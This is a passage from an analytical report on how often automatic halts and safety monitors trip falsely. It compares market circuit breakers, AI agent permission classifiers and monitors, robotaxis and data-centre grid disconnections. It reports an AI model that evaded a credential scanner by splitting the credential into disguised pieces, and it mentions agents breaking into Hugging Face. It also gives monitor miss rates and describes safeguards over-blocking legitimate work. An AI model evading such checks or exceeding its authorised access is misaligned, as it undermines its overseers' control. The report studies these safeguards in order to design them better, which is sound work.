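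Late openings were not the only cause. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, even though Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with the withdrawal of dealers and others who normally stand ready to trade.

The market-wide halt did not fire that morning because the S&P 500 index was out of date. It used Friday's closing price for any NYSE stock that had not yet opened there. The index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, while shares in the largest S&P 500 fund fell 8% at live prices. A correct index might well have passed the 7% fall that stops the market. But the fund reached its lowest point by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt might have interrupted the recovery.

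### 3 June 2024: a fault in the price bands

A software fault caused the false trips on 3 June 2024. The Consolidated Tape Association, which runs the data feed for NYSE-listed shares, reported a problem with its price bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. that may have come from a new software release. According to its statement, quoted in The Stack, it fixed the problem by switching to a backup data centre that was still running the old version.

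Faulty bands may have affected 49 securities whose trading paused during that hour, according to notices that FTF News quotes. The NYSE separated halts caused by faulty bands from those caused by correct ones, and considered cancelling only the first kind.

That morning the bands also let through trades they should have stopped. At about 9:50, Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell from about $622,000 to $185 within seconds, according to a letter to the SEC from Interactive Brokers (2024). Even a 10% band would have blocked any trade below about $560,000. The NYSE later cancelled all trades at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024). Interactive Brokers, a brokerage with an interest in the outcome, complained that exchanges' rules don't allow a trade within the published band to be reviewed as an error. That rule depends on the published bands being correct.

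### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a halt

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and no automatic halt stopped it. Its staff had missed one of its eight order-routing servers when installing new software. Old code on that server sent orders to the market without registering when they had been filled, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm traded about 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

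The exchanges already had pauses for single stocks, but these responded to large price moves. Knight was losing money on many stocks at once by repeatedly buying at the higher price and selling at the lower one, which did not require a large move in any of them. The pauses did not measure the number of orders from one firm or the size of its positions, which were the source of the danger.

Knight could have measured both. The account in which the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

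Knight's trading fault is a strong case for an automatic halt, because it did damage faster than people could diagnose it. The signal was also simple, since a limit on total positions can be applied without judging whether a trade makes sense. If a needless stop would have cost Knight $1 million, then under the cost rule it was worth stopping once the chance of such a fault passed about 0.2%.

### Why it is hard to say which halts were false

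A trading halt is easy to classify as a false trip only when the mechanism was faulty. After the 2024 fault, the NYSE could work out the correct bands and see which pauses would not have happened with them.

Regulators can also identify a rule that causes needless pauses without judging each pause separately. The cluster of pauses after 9:45 a.m. is one example. Another arose when a stock opened without any trades, because the bands could then be centred on an inaccurate price. The SEC announced a correction, citing "unnecessary trading pauses that are unrelated to extraordinary volatility", and the number of pauses later fell significantly.

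Judging whether a halt helped is much harder when the mechanism worked as designed. The danger is a panic that drives prices away from what shares are worth, and nobody can measure that directly. If prices recover afterward, the halt may have stopped a panic, or the fall may have been about to reverse anyway. If prices keep falling, the halt may have been useless because the news really was that bad, or it may have prevented a steeper fall. We would have to see the same day without the halt to know which explanation is right.

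Researchers could better estimate the effect of a halt by comparing days when the index fell just 7% with days when it fell slightly less. But according to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 had fallen that far during a day only 16 times since 1962. Pauses in single stocks are common enough to compare, but they may not reveal much about halting the whole market. The Federation's study, for instance, found that dealers were more reluctant to trade after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks.

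The same difficulty would arise with a halt that stops an AI agent on suspicion. Investigators could tell whether the detector had malfunctioned, but not always whether the agent would have gone on to do harm. AI developers have an advantage in that they can sometimes rerun the agent in a simulated copy of its environment with the halt switched off. The rerun would be informative only if the copy was realistic and the agent behaved the same way again.

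### What carries over to AI

People who know an AI system's trip point may change their behaviour. Suppose a data centre cuts power to a hall at 40 kilowatts, and restarting takes a day. As the reading approaches 40, customers with urgent jobs may hurry to finish them, which pushes the reading higher. If they can easily move their work elsewhere, they may stay well below the limit instead, as the exchanges expected traders to do with the narrower price bands. The evidence from markets does not show which response to expect, but it suggests that a false-trip rate estimated before a halt goes live could be wrong in either direction, and that operators should measure it again afterwards.

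Stopping one part of a connected system can also put more strain on the rest. Kodres points out that when one market slows or stops, traders move to another, which is why the designers of the US halts wanted shares and futures to stop together. If a halt shuts down one of three data centres that serve the same customers, their requests may move to the other two. Power draw and network traffic would then rise at those two centres, and their halts, if set to the same levels, could trip as well. Stopping all three together would avoid this, but a false trip would then cut off every customer.

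Connected halts are therefore likely to fire in clusters, whereas the formulas for industrial sensors assume a steady failure rate. The share of NYSE and Nasdaq stocks that had a single-stock pause rose from 1.4% in January 2020 to more than 28% in March, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. An operator who plans for the average number of trips may not have enough staff to investigate and restart every halted system on the worst day.

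## How often do automatic stops on today's AI models fire wrongly?

AI companies already run automatic stops on their models, and a few have published how often these fire on harmless work. All of these stops are software, so these figures can't show how a fail-closed circuit would perform, but they are the closest measured evidence for a halt that relies on a detector.

The most complete figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user before running each command, but in a setting called auto mode, software decides whether to allow each one. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

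### A fast filter and a slower check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the software checks. Actions that only read files go ahead unchecked. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the user can review them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

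The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages decide to block it, which is a version of requiring two detectors to agree.

Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

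| | False positives on real actions | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore overturns about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct alarms on overeager actions. By Bayes' rule, an alarm from the first stage multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 11, and alarms from both stages multiply them by about 200. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of blocks would be correct with the first stage alone and about 17% with both.

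The miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. The 17% figure comes from only nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

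### Blocking one action or ending the run

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps running. It receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without trying to get round the block. Anthropic gives false positives as a reason for this design, since a mistaken block then leads to one retry instead of ending the whole session.

Suppose a run includes 500 checked actions, all harmless, and each has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false blocks is 0.996<sup>500</sup>, or 13.5%. If every block halted the run, 86.5% of such runs would halt wrongly, and half of all runs would have halted by the 173rd action.

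Claude Code's auto mode halts the agent after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the user then has to take over approvals. If no user is present, as in a scheduled overnight job, Claude Code terminates the run.

If errors were independent, the chance of three false blocks in a row would be 0.004<sup>3</sup> for any particular three actions, or about 3 in 100,000 over a 500-action run. But an agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar, and the classifier may well block that too. If it wrongly blocked one retry in ten, the chance of three in a row over the run would rise to about 2%, and if it wrongly blocked half of them, to about 39%.

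The limit of twenty has a different weakness, because it doesn't scale with a session's length. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 5,000 checked actions would collect 20 false blocks on average, so it would have roughly an even chance of being halted when there was no danger. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer, but its current turn is interrupted only after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, so occasional false blocks don't accumulate over a long turn.

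Under the cost rule, blocks and halts should also have separate thresholds. Suppose a mistaken block costs $1, a mistaken halt of an overnight run costs $1,000, and either would prevent $100,000 of damage if the danger were real. Blocking is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 0.001%, but halting is worthwhile only once that probability passes about 1%.

The comparison assumes that a block prevents as much harm as a halt, but a persistent agent may find another way to carry out the blocked action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then got past the scanner by splitting the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoining them when the program ran.

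After incidents like this, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user can resume if the pause was a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less, but has not published either version's false alarm rate.

### Why outside tests find far more mistakes

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich found much higher error rates for auto mode. They tested it on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that are vague about what the agent may touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket on a system where other jobs have nearly identical names and must keep running.

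The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%, and let through 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead.

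But these edits explain only part of the difference. On the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Anthropic's 10,000 actions came from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues chose cases close to the boundary of what the user had allowed. To judge these cases correctly, the classifier would often need to know who owned a job or file. The agent can look this up, but Anthropic removes the answer from the transcript before the classifier receives it.

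Retries also inflated the false positive rate, because the agent often repeated a blocked command and each block counted as a separate error. Thirteen of the 22 false blocks came from one type of task, restarting services.

The classifier was stricter with requests about live systems than with those about test systems, as it should be under the cost rule. The false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the share of unsafe actions that auto mode caught rose only from about 12% to 25%. Most of the additional actions it blocked were therefore safe. These figures come from one model in April 2026, and another AI model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

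A third test gave a false positive rate between the other two. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. Auto mode, with a substitute model as its classifier, blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmless versions. It gave little protection against the dangerous versions, 62.7% of which ended in harm.

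Being stricter didn't help, because the text of the command is the same in the dangerous and harmless versions. When Wu and colleagues gave their own AI reviewer the whole conversation, it stopped more of the dangerous commands but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. They then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the reviewer a short report of its effects, such as which files changed. False blocks fell to 1.0%, and the reviewer blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. If the reviewer refused a command, the system restored the workspace to its earlier state.

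This makes the detector more like a pressure switch, since it responds to a measured effect instead of a description. The method works only for effects that can be undone. The sealed copy has no internet access, because nobody can recall data once it has left. A malicious tool might also behave well during the trial run and do damage later, a possibility the tests did not cover.

The false positive rate depends on the work being monitored as well as the detector, as it does with the detectors of training runs. An operator who relied on Anthropic's 0.4% figure for an agent that mostly restarts live services could badly misjudge how often the agent will be blocked.

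### How an update can change the rate

Companies revise these detectors far more often than engineers replace a pressure switch. In 2026 Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode with artificial dangerous actions, and then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement doesn't give a new false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change also increased false blocks.

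Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't establish either point, because false blocks alone could produce it. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would include a false block.

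The closest figure to a false positive rate for Codex's reviewer is 0.9%. According to Claw Times, OpenAI found that the reviewer would also have approved 99.1% of requests that its own employees had approved in March 2026. The remaining 0.9% are false positives only if the employees were right to approve those requests. The figure also covers only actions that would leave the agent's restricted workspace, since Codex runs most others without review. Claw Times adds that after a refusal, the agent found a safer route by itself more than half the time.

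A single update can sharply raise the rate of false stops. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for the reviewer, meant to help it detect dangerous actions. Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian false positive crisis* (2026) recounts that the reviewer began to treat routine uploads to private code repositories as data theft and the publication of ordinary software packages as attacks. OpenAI withdrew the change. In industrial terms, this was a common-cause failure, because everyone who installed the update got the same fault at once.

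### OpenAI's monitoring and the 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models it was still training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. First, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (the word or piece of a word it produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access.

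Halting at the first flag would make long runs almost impossible. Even at a rate of one wrong flag per million tokens, an agent that produced ten million tokens would trigger about ten false flags.

When the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so a run could continue for about an hour before anyone pauses it.

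The rule covers all training by trial and error and all testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, a more capable model that may pose a critical cybersecurity risk, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. This is needed whether or not the monitor finds anything, so it adds to the losses from false trips. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total computing it monitors.

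Staff can currently dismiss a false alert before it stops anything. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets fully autonomous shutdown as the goal for severe cases. Every false alert at the top level would then cause a false trip. The number of alerts that staff now dismiss would be the best guide to how often, but neither of OpenAI's August posts gives it.

As a rough comparison, an older OpenAI monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, based on figures reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand. But that monitor mostly checked employees' programming work after it was done. The new one covers models still in training, some of them working on hacking exercises, where harmless activity is much harder to tell from an attack.

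### Sending the request to a weaker model

Some safety classifiers detect misuse by the person making a request rather than mistakes by an agent, so their false positives are refusals of legitimate questions. The lowest published rates are well under 1%. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which block attempts to trick its models into giving dangerous help, raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company reported a rate of 0.05% for a newer version.

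Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a later change to the cybersecurity classifier also made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine programming.

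Anthropic made these mistakes less disruptive by rerouting most flagged requests instead of refusing them. When a classifier fires, a less capable model from its Opus range usually answers, and the user can see the switch. Rerouting lowers C in the cost rule, which justifies a lower trip point.

Independent tests of Fable 5 give an idea of how much users lose when its safeguards divert a task to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult tasks for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks, and it would have been zero if the safeguards had refused them outright. The two groups of tasks may not have been equally hard, so the difference is only a rough measure of the loss.

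The overall pass rate was 22.0%. If that is an average over all the tasks, the safeguards must have diverted about 15% of them. Nearly all of these diversions were presumably false positives, since the tasks came from a benchmark, not from people planning harm. The diversion rate for everyday questions could be far lower.

Anthropic has since made the safeguards fire less often. On the software vendor Waxell's blog, Kelly compares the newer Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for trusted customers. On a test of command-line work, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. The stricter safeguards therefore kept the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do.

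Rerouting protects people only if the weaker model can't do the same harm. As weaker models improve, fewer requests will meet that condition. Anthropic already applies safeguards to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 too. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that these models pass some high-risk requests to a less capable model and block others.

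## What does a false stop cost, and when is stopping itself dangerous?

Sending a question to a weaker model gives the user a slightly worse answer. Stopping a whole system can do far more harm, though how much varies widely. A training run may lose a few minutes of work and then resume, while a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash.

### Training runs

Developers of large AI models already expect their training runs to stop. Thousands of GPUs exchange results at every step, so when one fails, the others have to wait. To limit how much work is lost, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, the run goes back to the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since.

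The cost of one stop is therefore:

cost = (W + R) × H

W is the hours of work lost since the last checkpoint, R is the time until training resumes, and H is the hourly cost of the cluster. If stops come at random, W averages half the interval between checkpoints.

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Counting another 47 planned interruptions, the average stop therefore lost at most about 17 minutes. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the full cluster would cost about $49,000 an hour, and a 17-minute stop would cost about $14,000.

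Stops lose this little work partly because failures are so common that developers save their work often. Under John Young's 1974 formula, the best interval between checkpoints is about √(2SM), where S is the time needed to save one and M is the average time between failures. If saving takes 15 seconds and failures come every 3.1 hours, the best interval is about ten minutes. A stop then loses about five minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart.

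At Meta's rate, a run has about 236 unexpected interruptions a month. One false trip a month would add $14,000, or about 0.04%, to a monthly bill of $36 million.

But this assumes that the run restarts by itself, as Meta's nearly always did. A fail-closed halt normally stays latched until someone investigates the trip and resets it. If that takes a day, the same false trip costs about $1.2 million, or $7.2 million on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. It also uses up 3.3% of the month. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs had spent 97% of its time on productive training. One day-long false trip a month would roughly double the 3% of time that such a run loses. An operator who wants cheaper false trips should therefore help staff clear them faster before working on checkpoints.

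The number of halts matters too, because a trip on any one GPU holds up all the others. Even with two-out-of-three voting on each of 16,384 GPUs, the failure rates in the industrial example would give about six false trips a month, and investigating each one for a day would take up a fifth of the run.

### Suspending a model that the public uses

Stopping a training run mostly harms its owner, while much of the harm from stopping a model in public use falls on its customers, including those who had nothing to do with the danger.

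In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The case shows that a stop can cut off all users when nobody can limit it to the people it is meant for. Because officials made the decision, the case is not evidence of how accurate an automatic halt would be.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy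 the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

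A stop that reaches so many people needs much stronger evidence. Suppose that losing access costs each user $10 and that a correct stop prevents $10 billion of damage. Cutting off 1,000 suspect accounts costs $10,000, which is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes one in a million. Cutting off 100 million users costs $1 billion, which raises the threshold to about 9%.

Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department put a figure on the loss in their statements. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could fall back on a weaker one, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden removal had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

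Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, so those organisations regained access first. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and later on other companies' cloud platforms. A provider that has verified its customers in advance could exempt a similar list from the start of a stop.

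Whether this was a false stop is disputed. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in tests that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it called the order a misunderstanding. The Commerce Department did not concede a mistake. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on the risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so the withdrawal is consistent with either side's account.

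Other government agencies did not review the order, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have revealed the lack of nationality checks before the order took effect.

### Cars that stop in the road

A robotaxi can usually stop safely by pulling over. Stopping in a traffic lane is less safe, especially when many cars do it at once.

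On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Driverless Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some of them in the middle of the intersection (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, so some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion.

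This is a fail-closed rule, since a car without confirmation stays where it is. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution when its service was new, and it had worked in smaller outages. The trouble came when many cars needed confirmation at the same time. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request. They can handle 40 a minute, so a car that asks on an ordinary day gets a reply almost at once. If 500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits twelve and a half minutes.

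Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. An event that makes a system need permission can therefore also prevent that permission from reaching it. Axios adds that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could be in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo eventually suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they need less confirmation. This reduces false stops but removes a check on the software's judgement during an emergency. Waymo did not publish the number of confirmation requests or how many were unnecessary, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off.

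Pulling over can itself cause injury. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started a routine meant to bring the car to a safe state. The car moved towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her further. Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

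### Braking for nothing

Millions of ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. A false trip slows the car when the road is clear, and the main danger is to whoever is behind.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 kilometres per hour and the first brakes hard. If the second driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the second car covers another 33 metres before it starts to slow. If both cars then brake equally hard, they will collide unless the gap was at least that long.

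The emergency braking standard that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2024 limits false braking. In one test, a car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes during road repairs. In another, it passes between two parked cars. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, roughly a quarter to a third of a full emergency stop.

The tests cover two known causes of false braking, but they can't measure how often it happens on real roads. A car model that braked falsely once in 100,000 miles would probably pass both. Someone driving 12,000 miles a year would experience the fault about once in eight years, but a million cars driven that far would brake falsely about 120,000 times a year.

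Carmakers can also introduce the fault to many cars at once. In October 2021, Tesla sent a test version of its driver assistance software to 11,704 cars. Every copy had the same fault, as with the Codex reviewer. A communication error between two chips could make the cars brake unexpectedly, so Tesla withdrew the update and issued a recall.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously. If a large group of customers disconnects without warning, generators briefly produce more power than customers are using, and frequency and voltage rise.

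On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia dropped off the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review*. A component on a high-voltage line failed, and the line's protection correctly cut the line off. It then tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared. Each failed attempt caused another voltage dip, making six in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

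Data centres have batteries or flywheels that can take over during such dips, and many then return to the grid within moments. But some also count the dips, and typically three within a minute make the whole site switch to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that point and did not return for hours.

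The line's protection and the data centres' counters both worked as designed, but together they caused the loss of load. Voltage reached 7% above normal and operators had to lower it, though NERC found no threat to the grid's reliability that evening. It warned that a larger loss could be dangerous, as could reconnecting a lot of load too quickly.

The larger loss came two years later, on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the early findings for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. A line failed, apparently because of improperly tightened bolts, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which made a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, switch about a minute later. PJM put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its load at the time. The grid stayed stable, and customers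 reconnected within 30 minutes.

The first group's protection had created the disturbance that tripped the second group's, so an engineer who studied only one data centre would have missed this.

A chairman of one of PJM's committees said the data centres were "disconnecting too early", PJM reported. Switching to backup power early costs their owners only some diesel and protects expensive computers, but it leaves the grid operator to deal with the surplus power. A company that sets a trip point based only on its own losses will tend to choose one that is too sensitive for everyone else.

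Regulators have been slow to impose a different setting. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert sent to grid companies in May, set out seven actions, including collecting data centres' protection settings and making sure that a fault which clears normally doesn't cause the grid to lose any data centre load. The companies had to report their progress by August but did not have to take the actions.

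In July, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year for FERC's approval (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). The proposed rules apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more with a high-voltage connection (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

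This first set doesn't specify which voltage dips a data centre has to tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to add that in 2027. In the meantime, PJM has proposed its own rule, which it says would have reduced the impact of the July event (PJM, 2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year from 16 January 2027.

A halt that cut power to an AI data centre would affect the grid in the same way, even though the computers would stop instead of switching to backup power. If a faulty update tripped the halts at several large sites together, the loss could exceed that of July 2026. Designers could avoid a sudden drop by stopping the chips in groups, but part of the system would keep running until the last group stopped. Shedding 1,000 megawatts at 100 megawatts a minute would take ten minutes.

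### Why some stops cost more than others

The four settings differ in whether there is a safe state to stop in, how many units stop together, what a restart can't undo, and how the restart works.

| Setting | State after a stop | What stops together | What a restart can't undo | How it restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Safe, with a recent checkpoint | Every GPU in the run | A few minutes of work, and any delay | Automatically, unless a latch holds it |
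| Public model | Safe for the provider, but not always for customers | Possibly every user | Missed work, and harm to services without a substitute | In stages, by customer or platform |
| Vehicle | Safe when parked, but not always in a lane | One car, or a whole fleet | Any collision or blocked ambulance | By moving off, sometimes after confirmation |
| Data centre on the grid | Safe for the site, but a strain on the grid | Every site with similar settings | Any damage from the surge | Gradually, to avoid a second disturbance |

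AI agents often have no safe state unless someone designs one. An agent moving records between two databases may delete the old copies before writing the new ones, so stopping it in between could lose the records even though it was doing nothing wrong. Database engineers avoid this by grouping such steps into a transaction, which either completes or leaves everything as it was. A halt does much less harm when an agent works through transactions, or in a copy of the workspace, than when it acts directly on live systems.

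Simultaneous stops do more harm than the same number spread over time. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each has one false trip a year that lasts an hour. If the trips are independent, usually no agent is stopped, and when one is, the others can easily cover for it. If a shared fault trips all 1,000 together, the company loses the same number of agent-hours but has no agents for an hour. The average false-trip rate is the same in both cases, so a designer also needs to estimate how many halts could trip together.

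If staff can reverse a stop in minutes, the trip point can be sensitive. It should be higher when restarting is slow or hazardous, as in a chemical plant, because each false trip does more harm. The most extreme proposals would disable chips permanently, so a false trip would destroy the hardware's value.

### Slowing, isolating or degrading before stopping

A designer can make false trips less disruptive by putting milder responses before the full stop. The system can slow down, for example by limiting how many actions an agent takes per minute. It can isolate the agent by cutting its network connection while keeping its work in memory. It can also degrade the service, as Anthropic does when it passes a request to a weaker model.

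The milder responses still need accurate detectors if they are triggered often. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Before that, the weaker model had often answered questions about everyday matters such as lab results.

The main weakness of a graduated response is that it gives a real danger more time to do harm. Knight Capital's faulty trading system lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. Suppose an automatic mechanism had cut its orders to a tenth and given staff ten minutes to find the fault. If losses had fallen in proportion, the firm would still have lost about $10.2 million before trading was fully halted.

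That could still be a good policy when most alarms are false. Suppose a needless stop costs Knight $1 million and needlessly slowing down costs $100,000. Let p be the probability that the fault is real. Slowing down first is cheaper than stopping when:

p × $10.2 million < (1 − p) × $900,000

The firm should carry on if p is below about 0.02%, slow down if it is between about 0.02% and 8%, and stop at once if it is above about 8%. If the firm could only stop or carry on, it should stop once p reached about 0.2%.

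The calculation depends heavily on staff reaching the right answer in ten minutes, and Knight's staff failed to do so in 45. If the slow stage had lasted 45 minutes, it would have cost about $46 million, and the upper threshold would have fallen from 8% to about 2%.

Slowing an agent down also helps little when one action does most of the harm. An agent that can leak a password in a single message will do as much damage at a tenth of its normal speed. Isolating the agent before it sends the message would prevent the leak, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting files on its own machine. A designer has to match the first response to the danger, which requires knowing more about the danger than a full stop would.

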